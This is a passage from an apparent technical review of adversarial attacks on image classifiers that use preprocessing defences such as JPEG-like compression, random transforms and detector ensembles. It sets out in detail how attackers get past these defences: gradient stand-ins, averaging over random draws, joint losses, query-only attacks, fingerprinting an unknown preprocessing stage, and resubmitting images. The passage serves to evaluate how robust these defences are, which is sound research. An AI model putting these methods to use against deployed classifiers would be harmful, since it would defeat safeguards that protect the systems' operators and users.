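| none, FD left out | true derivative, averaged over 30 draws | 40% after 50 rounds, 90% after 7,424 |
| identity or a smooth stand-in | true derivative, averaged over 30 draws | not reported |

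With the identity in place of FD, the repaired attack differs from the search only in that it computes the gradient at FD(x), the image that the rest of the system receives, instead of at x. This adds one compression per round, which takes very little time compared with 30 passes through the classifier.

The change could matter a lot in a long search. Suppose a candidate gets the target label with probability 0.999 without FD, but only 0.2 behind it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the target label's score is the probability minus 1, which is −0.001 without FD and −0.8 with it. If the attacker leaves FD out, the attack looks nearly finished and the loss is almost flat, although the candidate still fails against the real system. Rescaling each gradient to a fixed length keeps the image moving, but the direction doesn't reflect what FD removed. Some of the images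 that took thousands of rounds may have been stuck like this.

The repaired attack should also depend less on depth. One identity function can stand in for any number of FD copies, and the attacker computes the gradient at the output of the last copy. If a second or third copy changes the image, the attack accounts for that change from the first round.

BPDA's results against FD alone are also a reason to expect less. FD moves no pixels, so the identity should approximate it reasonably well, yet BPDA reached only 16% after 50 rounds in FenceBox and 27% at the limit. The search did better against FD and RDG combined, which should be the harder target. This may be because averaging over distortions produces perturbations that also survive compression, or because the BPDA run was weak, since it stopped at the limit instead of continuing to adjust the perturbation within it. A better attack on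 FD+RDG might therefore need a better optimiser as well as better derivatives.

### Smoothing the rounding step

The identity function is the crudest stand-in for compression. Researchers have built several differentiable versions of JPEG, and the same methods could work for FD because it differs from JPEG mainly in its quantisation table.

Some of these versions add less than they seem to. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a method for altering photographs to stop other people using them to train a deepfake generator, even after JPEG compression. It keeps the real rounding in the forward pass and gives the rounding step alone a derivative of 1. Every pixel then has a non-zero gradient, whereas with standard JPEG none does. But the colour conversion, cosine transform and division by the quantisation step that come before the rounding are each reversed after it, so their derivatives multiply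 to the identity matrix. For these steps, the gradient is therefore the same as if the whole of JPEG were replaced with the identity. Only details such as clipping pixel values to the allowed range would make a difference.

A smooth curve in place of the rounding step gives the attacker more information. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, put a differentiable approximation of JPEG into the model they attacked. Their approximation, from 2017, replaces rounding with a cubic polynomial, where [v] is v rounded to the nearest whole number:

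r(v) = [v] + (v − [v])³, with derivative 3(v − [v])²

The derivative is zero at a whole number and rises to 0.75 at the point where rounding switches to the next one. With a quantisation step of 30, three coefficients that all round to 60 get very different gradients:

| Coefficient | After rounding | True derivative | Identity | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 68 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 |
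| 74 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

The coefficient at 74 needs to rise by just over 1 to be rounded to 90, while the one at 62 needs to rise by more than 13. The cubic gives the first about 49 times as much weight as the second, while the identity weights them equally. Blind search has to find coefficients near a rounding threshold, like the first, by chance.

Shin and Song report a success rate up to 691 times that of their baseline method against a model that uses JPEG as a defence. They combined several models with different compression levels so that the images would survive more than one setting, which an attacker who knows FD's fixed table would not need to do. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the baseline must have succeeded on less than 0.15% of images in the 691-fold case. The large factor therefore shows how badly an attack can do when it ignores compression, and is not a comparison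 of the cubic with the identity.

The cubic's derivative is zero at every multiple of the quantisation step, and after the first copy of FD every coefficient is such a multiple. An attacker who gives each copy its own cubic would therefore get no gradient through FD×2 and might conclude that the second copy had blocked the attack. The attacker can avoid this by using a single cubic for all the copies, since in exact arithmetic they have the same effect as one copy.

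*JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes another approximation, which avoids the flat spots by replacing rounding with random noise as wide as the quantisation step. Its derivative is 1, like the identity's, but averaging over the noise can help the attacker favour perturbations with enough margin to survive rounding.

A smooth version of JPEG may also remove less detail than the real one. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019), on designing cameras whose photographs are easier to check for tampering, uses a differentiable JPEG whose quality level 50 corresponds to about level 80 in a standard encoder, measured by signal-to-noise ratio. The module gives results equivalent to real JPEG when ordinary rounding replaces the smooth approximation. An attacker who used only the smooth version would test candidates against compression that is too mild, so the forward pass still has to run the real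 stage.

### Training a network to copy one stage

Qiu and colleagues trained their auto-encoder to imitate both the compression and the random distortion, but no fixed network can imitate a random distortion closely. FD alone always gives the same output for the same image, so a network could learn to imitate it much more closely than it could imitate the whole pipeline. The attacker could leave the distortion out of the training and use its true derivative. Even the identity is fairly close to FD. If the coefficients are spread evenly between rounding points, FD changes an image by about 0.03 per pixel value, a fifth of the auto-encoder's error of 0.16.

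However, a more accurate copy does not always give a better gradient. A network that imitated FD perfectly would have the same flat steps, so its derivative would be zero almost everywhere. The attacker wants a copy that is accurate about which coefficients are close to switching but smooth enough to give a useful gradient, and the cubic already provides this without training. The auto-encoder's failure therefore leaves open how well an attacker could approximate the one stage that needs approximating.

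### What happened with ME-Net

ME-Net drops pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. It is a useful precedent because it also combines a random, differentiable step with a non-differentiable one. Its designers ran PGD with the identity in place of all the preprocessing. They repeated the attack from several random starting points but did not average over the random choice of pixels.

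They also tried two attacks of their own. One computed a perturbation for the rebuilt image and added it to the original, and the other restricted the gradient to broad image structures. Both did worse than plain BPDA, and Tramèr and colleagues took this as evidence that neither was the right attack for this defence.

The re-evaluation used CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 200 PGD steps. Averaging over 40 random masks made the largest difference:

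| Version of ME-Net | Accuracy with the identity for all preprocessing | Accuracy with averaging added |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| With adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Standard training, slower reconstruction method | not tested | 13% |

Without ME-Net, an adversarially trained network of the same kind keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding the preprocessing made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used during training was probably too weak.

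They also tried the equivalent of approximating FD alone, using the true derivative for the pixel-dropping and the identity only for the reconstruction. This did slightly worse than 15%, which is the best evidence against expecting a large gain on FD+RDG. But the two random stages differ in how they affect the gradient. Dropping a pixel sets its derivative to 0 and leaves the others at 1. It never sends a gradient to the wrong pixel, so the identity loses little. RDG moves most pixels, so the identity sends most of the gradient to the wrong place. The reconstruction also did very little on CIFAR-10, where its output was roughly the same as the image with missing pixels.

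Differentiating the random stage had a clearer benefit against Mixup Inference, another defence in the same paper, which blends the input with other images before classifying it. The designers' adaptive attack averaged several finished perturbations and left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead carried the gradient back through the blending at each of 50 steps, which lowered accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the defence had 42.5%, so the blending added almost no protection.

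### The defenders' reply

Qiu and colleagues argue that a sufficiently random stage is hard to approximate with any fixed differentiable function, including a neural network. Their auto-encoder test supports this, as does later work in which trained approximations of barrages of random transformations performed badly.

But the attacker doesn't need a fixed function, because each draw of RDG has a known derivative once its random numbers are fixed. Randomness still makes the attack harder, since EOT reached only 82% against RDG alone in FenceBox. The difficulty comes from finding one image that works under many distortions, not from a lack of derivatives.

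The reply is stronger when a single stage is both random and non-differentiable, because the attacker then needs a suitable stand-in for every random draw. SHIELD is such a stage, but it leaves pixels in place, and an attack using only the identity as its stand-in reached 65% against it in FenceBox. A stage that moved pixels at random and had no usable derivative would test the argument better.

A poor stand-in can also make a defence look more robust than it is, as happened when evaluators used the identity instead of exact gradients on the diffusion-based defences described earlier.

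### A test of the round counts

The missing experiment is to run the repaired attack for 200 rounds against one, two and three copies of FD, using the same 100 images and perturbation limit as the original search. At the original speed of about 7.2 seconds a round, all three runs would take a little over an hour.

If the attack broke most images at every depth, the steep growth in the published counts would come mainly from searching blindly. If the attack still slowed down sharply with each copy, that would be much stronger evidence that extra copies protect the classifier. Replacing the identity with the cubic would then show whether the stand-in caused the slowdown.

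So far, the published counts give only upper bounds on the number of rounds an attacker needs. The search reached 90% against FD+RDG in 7,424 rounds, but a better attack could need far fewer. The entries marked "over 10,000" for FD×2+RDG and FD×3+RDG are lower bounds for this search only, and another attack might break those defences in fewer rounds.

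## What stacking achieved in other defences

Several researchers have attacked combined defences with more guidance than partial-gradient search has. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked directly whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They took the role of a white-box attacker against three combinations, using samples of up to 100 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Instead of setting a perturbation limit and counting successes, they measured how large the perturbation had to be. Their attack looks for the δ that minimises

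‖δ‖² + c · J(f(x + δ))

where J is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and c sets how much that matters relative to keeping δ small. The attack succeeded on every image against all three combinations, so the useful comparison is between the distortions. These are ordinary Euclidean lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

### Feature squeezing

The first combination, feature squeezing, uses two operations that its designers chose to complement each other. Rounding the colour values removes small changes to many pixels, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, removes large changes to a few. The system classifies the original, rounded and smoothed images, and rejects the input if any two sets of class probabilities differ too much. The designers reported that it distinguished adversarial images from ordinary ones with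 99.74% accuracy when attackers were unaware of the defence.

He et al. differentiated the median filter. For rounding, they used partial-gradient search and restarted it from several random points. Qiu et al. tried the same kind of search on FD three years later. Against the combined detector, He et al. took the gradient from the original and smoothed branches and used the rounded branch only in the final check.

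| Defence | Average distortion, MNIST | Average distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination needed a distortion of 4.76, 23% more than rounding alone. He and colleagues call this very small, which is debatable. It is a root-mean-square change of 0.17 per pixel, more than three times the limit in the FD experiments, so this defence might have appeared to offer real protection in a test with a fixed limit.

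On CIFAR-10, beating the combined detector took less distortion than beating rounding alone. An image that passes the combined detector gets similar probabilities with and without rounding, so it should nearly always beat rounding alone too. The figure of 0.945 for rounding alone is therefore probably well above the true minimum, because the blind search missed smaller perturbations. Following the gradient through the smoothed branch seems to have led to changes that also survive rounding.

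More guidance did not always help, though. He et al. also tried an attack that accounts for rounding by optimising the probability that each pixel takes each allowed value. It beat 1-bit rounding on every MNIST image, but with an average distortion of 7.49, nearly twice that of the blind search. This is partly because all its candidates are rounded images, and rounding the original digits already introduces a distortion of 2.57.

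### One loss for all the parts

The next defence, an ensemble of specialists, has 21 classifiers for the ten digits. One generalist covers all the classes. Each digit also has two specialists, one for the classes that attacks most often confuse it with and one for the remaining classes. When the relevant classifiers disagree, confidence drops and the system can reject the image. The designers assumed that an attacker could not fool them all at once.

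To do exactly that, He and colleagues added up the penalties:

‖δ‖² + c · Σⱼ J(fⱼ(x + δ), t)

Here t is the target label, and the sum covers every classifier that can output t. Each digit's two specialists divide the classes between them, so one specialist from each pair can output t. Together with the generalist, that makes eleven classifiers. At every step, any of the eleven that does not yet output t adds to the penalty. The resulting images got a unanimous vote for t at an average distortion of 2.50, 81% more than the 1.38 for a single classifier. Some of that increase may come from the greater difficulty of a targeted attack, since the single-classifier figure appears to be for an untargeted one.

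The last combination joins three detectors that nobody had designed to work together. One is a network that inspects the image (Gong), another inspects the classifier's inner layers (Metzen), and the third measures how unusual the final hidden layer looks (Feinman). The system rejects an image if any of them flags it. He and colleagues turned the classifier and detectors into a single classifier with an extra class for "adversarial", whose score is

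(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, where D(x) = maxⱼ Dⱼ(x)

F(x)ᵢ is the ordinary score for class i, and Dⱼ is positive when detector j flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If the largest Dⱼ is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and becomes the predicted label, but if the largest Dⱼ is −0.5, it scores 4 and the top ordinary class is predicted instead. An ordinary attack that aims for any wrong label except the extra one therefore has to fool the classifier and all three detectors at once.

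The required distortion rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three. He and colleagues say that the strongest single detector needed nearly as much, but give no figure for it. They did measure how often images made to beat one detector also beat another:

| Images made to beat | Also beat Gong | Also beat Metzen | Also beat Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
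| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector adds very little to Gong's or Metzen's, because almost every adversarial example that fools either of those also fools Feinman's. An example that fools Gong's or Metzen's detector fools the other only about half the time, so an attacker who ignored one of them would often fail. An attacker who optimises a joint loss against both removes most of the benefit of combining them.

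He and colleagues do not report how much the combinations reduce accuracy on ordinary images. They left CIFAR-10 out of the specialist test because the published networks were too inaccurate on it.

Attackers still use the same idea. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) averages the attack's loss over several ways of cropping and resizing a face, aiming to make the attack work whichever one an unknown system applies.

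### A barrage of random transforms

The parts in those ensembles run side by side, so the attacker gets a separate signal from each. BaRT has many more parts and applies them in sequence. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) argue that many weak defences can make a strong one if the system combines them at random. According to NVIDIA's article on the project, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, earlier work had broken only combinations of three or fewer transforms.

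BaRT's 25 transforms include noise, colour rounding, zooming and changes to the image's frequencies. The team confirmed that they could defeat each one alone every time. For each image, the system picks up to ten, with random settings, and passes the result to a network trained on transformed images. Their attack used trained stand-ins for the transforms and averaged over as many as 40 random draws. NVIDIA gives these results on ImageNet:

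| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Correct label in top five under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no defence | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| With 5 transforms | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| With 10 transforms | 65% | 36% | 57% |

Going from five transforms to ten more than doubled top-one accuracy under attack, to 36%, without further reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The success rate of targeted attacks fell to 0%. Top-five accuracy under attack rose by only 6 points, so most of the gain came from ranking the correct label first more often. The paper's headline claim of a 24-fold improvement compares the 36% with 1.5% for an adversarially trained Inception v3.

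Their explanation is that no single perturbation can work against so many possible combinations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts n!/(n − k)! ordered ways to choose k transforms from n. For 10 out of 25, that is about 12 trillion, not counting their random settings. However, the count is a poor guide to how hard the attack is. EOT estimates an average, and the precision of the estimate depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker samples. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

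### Stronger attacks on BaRT

Sitawarin and colleagues cut BaRT's accuracy to 25% by using true derivatives instead of trained stand-ins wherever they could. The stand-ins were limited by their design and may also have settled on a poor fit in training. Stacking caused a further problem because the attacker had trained each stand-in on unaltered photographs, but during the attack most of them received images that other transforms had already changed.

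Each additional transform also adds another inaccurate derivative, so some of the improvement from five transforms to ten may have come from a weaker attack. This effect can't be separated from a real gain in robustness in Raff and colleagues' results, because the attack computed gradients through the same kind of substitute at every depth.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best random stack they could. They started from 33 types of transform, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and tuned how often and how strongly each one acts with an automated search. The system averages its predictions over several transformed copies of the image. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette.

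| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, no defence | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary images, tuned stack | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| Tuned stack under standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Tuned stack under the new attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |
| Tuned stack with adversarial training, new attack | 41.3% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial training alone, under attack | 45.3% | 37.1% |

On Imagenette, the new attack reduced the tuned stack's accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing, because it handled noisy gradients better than standard EOT. In theory, for a simplified version of the problem, the attack's remaining error after T steps is roughly 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures how much the gradient varies between draws. Of the three changes described earlier, those to the loss and the gradient calculation reduce σ, and momentum reduces the effect of the remaining variation. Momentum alone reduced accuracy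 to 23%, while the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%.

Standard tests missed almost all of this. AutoAttack, a widely used collection of four attacks, left 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette even with averaging. It usually stops at its first success, and a single success proves little against a randomised defence.

On both datasets, the stack combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the 50-step attack used in training was too weak. The stack's advantage is its accuracy on ordinary Imagenette images, which is 89.0%, compared with 78.3% for the adversarially trained network.

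The new attack requires differentiable transforms, and Sitawarin and colleagues did not run it against full BaRT. The lowest accuracy they report for that defence is therefore 25%, and later results differ on how much protection remains. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) counts BaRT among the few defences that have remained robust, citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a tailored attack. *DRIFT*, which uses BaRT as a baseline, reports accuracy close to zero on four networks when the attacker combines BPDA and EOT. That test used a perturbation limit of 4/255, a quarter of the limit in the test that left 25% accuracy, so the implementations or training probably differ considerably.

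### Counting arrangements

A smaller experiment shows more clearly why the number of combinations can mislead. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) put noise-removing autoencoders between the layers of a classifier and switched each one on or off at random. They counted 64 arrangements for eight such positions, but the correct number is 2⁸, or 256. If an attack worked on only one of 64 arrangements, it would succeed once in 64 attempts, and each extra position would halve its chances.

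The MNIST test used three positions, which give eight arrangements, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.0% to 97.2%. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 14% of images when it did not account for the defence, and on 98% when it ran against the changing defence and was exposed to all eight arrangements during the attack.

The eight arrangements fell into roughly two groups, depending on whether they had an autoencoder at the input. Images made to beat the arrangement with all three autoencoders also beat the others with one at the input 78 to 96% of the time, but almost never beat those without one there. The attack found perturbations that worked on both groups. Adam and colleagues believe that a network with 25 or more layers would make the attack computationally infeasible, but they did not test one. The attack needs a useful average gradient, and it does not have to try every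 arrangement to get one.

### What each extra transform costs

The best evidence on the effect of depth comes from *Beware the Black-Box*, which tested BaRT on CIFAR-10 with 1, 4, 7 and 10 transforms, retraining the network to handle them. The attacker could not see inside the defence, so they used its outputs to label training images, trained a substitute network on those images, and attacked the substitute. The results below are for an untargeted attack with access to the whole training set.

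| Transforms | Accuracy on ordinary images | Loss from the defence (points) | Accuracy under attack | Gain from the defence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% | – | 25.9% | – |
| 1 | 85.7% | 7.1 | 39.8% | 13.9 |
| 4 | 75.1% | 17.7 | 44.3% | 18.4 |
| 7 | 61.1% | 31.6 | 42.6% | 16.7 |
| 10 | 48.7% | 44.1 | 38.2% | 12.3 |

The first transform provides most of the benefit. Adding three more raises accuracy under attack by 4.5 points but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 10.6, and adding more after that lowers both. With ten transforms, the defence is less accurate under attack than with one. The pattern is the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, except that accuracy under attack peaks later. The gains under attack were 22.8, 27.3, 30.6 and 25.4 points for 1, 4, 6 and 8 transforms, while the loss on ordinary images grew from 3.2 to 22.1 points.

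Deep stacks did worst against weak attackers. When the attacker had only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images, one transform raised accuracy by 8.9 points, but ten lowered it by 20.8. The weaker attack did less damage, so the errors that ten transforms caused outweighed the protection they gave.

The accuracy lost to stacked transforms depends on the images and the training method. On ImageNet, BaRT lost 11 percentage points with either five or ten transforms. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so it can lose more detail and remain recognisable. On transformed CIFAR-10 images, a network trained from scratch reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for one that began with ordinary training.

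In the same tests, the two-pass form of FD, with the coarser rounding that *Beware the Black-Box* chose for CIFAR-10, lost 21.5 points on ordinary images and gained 13.8 under attack. A single BaRT transform gained about as much under attack but lost only a third as many points on ordinary images.

### When another part helps

One combined defence, Buffer Zones (BUZz), did improve substantially as classifiers were added. It gives each classifier its own fixed, secret transformation and rejects an image unless all the classifiers agree. In the same CIFAR-10 test, two classifiers raised accuracy under attack by 49.3 points and eight raised it by 66.7, counting rejected attacks as successes. The accuracy loss on ordinary images also grew, from 7.7 to 17.1 points.

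The ensemble of specialists also relied on agreement, but an attack using the joint loss beat it on every image. The difference most likely comes from what the attackers knew. He et al. could differentiate every specialist, while the attacker against BUZz did not know the secret transformations and had only a substitute network. A white-box attacker would know the transformations, but *Beware the Black-Box* did not test BUZz against one.

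A simple calculation shows how much added parts can achieve once the attacker has all their gradients. Suppose that part j alone requires a perturbation of length dⱼ, and that each part responds roughly linearly to small changes. The smallest perturbation that beats all the parts depends on the directions of their gradients:

| Directions of the parts' gradients | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| All the same | the largest dⱼ |
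| All at right angles | √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) |
| Partly opposed | can be larger still, or there may be none |

If the changes needed to fool each part of a defence are equal in size and at right angles to each other, the total distortion grows as √n, so four parts need twice the distortion of one. For the eleven classifiers in the specialist defence, this gives 1.38 × √11, or about 4.6. The measured distortion was much lower, at 2.50, which suggests that the same changes fooled many of the classifiers.

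The calculation is also a reason why a low transfer rate can be misleading. Adam and colleagues trained pairs of networks to have perpendicular gradients, and typically only 17% of the images that fooled one network also fooled the other, compared with 92% for pairs with parallel gradients. The perpendicular pairs look almost independent in that test, but if each network alone needs the same distortion, an attacker who optimises against both needs only 41% more (a factor of √2).

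A factor of √n can still matter under a fixed perturbation limit, because some images that needed a perturbation just under the limit will now need one above it. Parts with opposed gradients would help more, but they are hard to build because all the parts must agree on ordinary images. Neither makes the number of attempts grow exponentially.

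## Attacking through queries alone

Most of the attacks described so far follow at least part of the gradient. An attacker can instead submit images and learn only from the outputs. Score-based attacks use the probability the system returns for each class, while decision-based attacks use only the winning label. Researchers developed both kinds for black-box attackers, who cannot see the model, but a white-box attacker can also run them on a private copy when the gradient is missing or looks unreliable.

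### Estimating a gradient from scores

The basic method is to move the image a short distance in a random direction and see how the score changes. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, write the usual estimate as

g(x) = u · [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ

Here f is a number the attacker wants to lower, such as the correct label's lead over the next best. The direction u holds one random number for each pixel value, and μ sets the size of the probe. A single direction gives little information about 150,528 pixel values, so the attacker averages over many.

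Rounding does not stop the method because a query measures the effect of a finite change, not the infinitely small one that a derivative describes. Suppose a stage rounds the earlier pixel, at 0.43, to one decimal place, and the loss is the square of the rounded value. Raising the pixel by 0.01 changes nothing, so the estimated slope is 0. Raising it by 0.03 lifts the loss from 0.16 to 0.25, a slope of 3. Without rounding, the slope would be about 0.86. Estimates for one pixel are therefore erratic, but a probe moves every pixel at once. With μ at 0.01 and pixel values spread evenly, each probe changes how about 8% of them round, or 12,000 values in a typical image.

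Very small probes work badly against a coarse stage. With μ at 0.0001, only about 120 values change, and each jumps by a thousand times the size of the probe. The attacker therefore needs larger probes, which measure the slope less precisely.

Attacking an undefended model takes a modest number of queries. Qin and colleagues ran an untargeted version of NES, an attack of this type, on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, changing each pixel value by up to 0.05. It succeeded on every image, after 1,032 queries on average.

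### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do not estimate a gradient at all. Their attack keeps every pixel value at the edge of the allowed range, ε above or below the original:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with a random sign for each colour.
2. Pick a random square and give each colour channel in it a random sign.
3. Query the system. Keep the change if the loss improves and discard it otherwise.
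4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the attack goes on.

The untargeted results on ImageNet, with ε at 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, were as follows. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Undefended network | Average queries | Median queries | Images on which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 1 | 0% |

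The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images.

Random search can also succeed where a gradient exists but is misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, using ℓ2 perturbations of size at most 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

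A stage can still hinder the search by erasing the changes it tries, but compression like FD is poorly suited to this. When ε is 0.05, switching a square from −ε to +ε changes its pixels by about 25 brightness levels. In an 8 by 8 block that lies wholly inside the square, this changes the coefficient for average brightness by about 200, far more than FD's rounding steps of 20 or 30. The change should survive any number of copies of FD, although the random distortion would still make the scores noisy.

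### Working from the label alone

Decision-based attacks get less information from each query. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts with a heavily perturbed image that the model already mislabels, then shrinks the perturbation while keeping the label wrong. It tries random steps and discards those that fail.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also use the failures. Each iteration has three steps:

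1. Search between the current adversarial image and the original, halving the gap each time, until the image sits almost exactly on the boundary where the label changes.
2. Submit B slightly altered copies of that image, and average their random directions u_b, counting each as +1 if the copy is adversarial and −1 if it isn't: (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b, where φ is that +1 or −1. The result points roughly towards the adversarial side.
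3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the image is adversarial, and return to step 1.

B starts at 100 and grows, so the second step uses most of the queries. The next table gives the median ℓ2 perturbation size for 100 ImageNet images on an undefended ResNet-50.

| Queries per image | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 11.0 |

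The FD experiments limit the root-mean-square change to 0.05, which corresponds to a length of 19.4 at this image size. A targeted attack using only labels therefore needs somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 queries to bring the median image within that limit.

Non-differentiability is no obstacle in principle, because the label of any classifier is already a step function, constant almost everywhere with a jump at the decision boundary, where the attack works. Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a fully non-differentiable system that turns each pixel black or white and passes the result to a random forest, a vote among decision trees. With the threshold at 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial images were within a distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With the threshold at 0.5, the attack was harder because most pixels had to change by at least 0.4 to flip, and a 99% success rate at the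 same distance took 25,000 queries.

### Stages that waste queries

The more general difficulty is that some changes to an input do not affect a preprocessing stage's output. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much this hinders an attacker who does not know the stage is there.

If a service shrinks a 1,024-pixel-wide image to 224 by keeping one pixel out of about every 21, an attacker who varies the whole image puts 95% of the perturbation into pixels that the service discards. To change the remaining pixels by the same amount, the total perturbation has to be √21, or about 4.6, times as long. The measured increase for HopSkipJump was from 3.6 to 16.5, also a factor of 4.6.

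There are two ways to account for a known stage:

- For cropping and resizing, the attacker submits images already at the network's own size, so the stage leaves them unchanged. After finding an adversarial image, the attacker computes the smallest change to the original that turns into it.
- For rounding and JPEG, the attacker applies the stage to each probe before submitting it, and records the direction that reached the network instead of the one originally drawn. A smooth approximation then carries the estimated gradient back through the stage. For JPEG, this is the cubic version from Shin and Song.

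These are the average perturbation sizes after 5,000 queries per image, for untargeted HopSkipJump against a ResNet-18:

| Stage | Attack ignores the stage | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, averaging neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
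| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

An attack that ignores the preprocessing stage produces a perturbation up to seven times as large as it would without the stage. Accounting for the stage removes most of that increase. If the stage averages pixels, some of the increase is unavoidable, because to shift the average of four equally weighted pixels by one unit, an attacker must shift all four by one unit, which doubles the perturbation's length.

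The adversarial image is closer to the original with JPEG than with no defence, probably because a small change can push a coefficient over a rounding threshold, and rounding then enlarges the change to a whole step. Among the targeted attacks, one needed less distortion with JPEG than without it (25.1 against 32.2), but another needed slightly more (21.0 against 19.1).

More queries did not make up for ignoring the preprocessing stage. For the resize that keeps single pixels, the attack that accounted for the stage found perturbations 4.5 to 4.8 times smaller at every budget from 500 to 50,000 queries. For JPEG, the advantage grew from 1.1 times at 500 queries to 2.5 times beyond 10,000. This supports the suspicion that a search which ignores FD overstates how much work it takes to attack FD. Tuning also mattered, since with default settings the attack that accounted for JPEG needed a distortion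 of 22.2, which was worse than the tuned attack that ignored JPEG.

An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing stage can often identify it before attacking. Sitawarin and colleagues start with two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels. They change both images in ways that a guessed stage would erase. If both images keep their original labels over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. On models hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, this took about 50 queries for a crop, 70 for a JPEG quality setting and 632 for an arbitrary resize. The attacker does this once and can then attack any number of images.

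The gains were smaller for chained stages. For resizing, cropping and JPEG in sequence, accounting for the stages reduced the targeted distortion from 283 to 154. The same attack needed a distortion of 20 to 36 for resizing alone and 21 for JPEG alone, so the stack was harder to attack than either of those stages.

However, the method assumes that applying the stages twice gives the same result as applying them once. This pipeline resizes to 256 pixels and crops to 224, so a second pass crops the image again unless the attacker adds a border first. The assumption holds for a simpler chain of resizing and 6-bit rounding, but the distortion there still fell only from 90 to 49. It should also hold for repeated copies of FD.

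### Submitting the same image again

Randomness also lets the attacker keep submitting the same image until the system makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a random defence classifies an image correctly with probability p on each independent try, it survives N tries with probability p^N.

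| Chance of a correct label on each try | After 20 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |

A randomised defence that is right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of being right 20 times in a row. A deterministic defence gives the same answer every time, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker.

The 36% applies to a single image with p = 0.95. If 95% is an average over many images, 36% is the lowest possible survival rate, because p can differ between images. For example, if the system gets half the images right every time and each of the others right 90% of the time, the average is still 95%, but 56% of the images survive 20 tries.

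An attacker could also exploit any lucky successes in the FD+RDG search by submitting the same image repeatedly. An image that gets the target label on one random draw in 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 submissions.

Lucas and colleagues tested repeated tries against randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped them into votes. The accuracy of a fixed-seed version, which used the same noise for every prediction, stayed constant as the number of tries grew. The random version's accuracy fell below that, even with 100 copies per vote.

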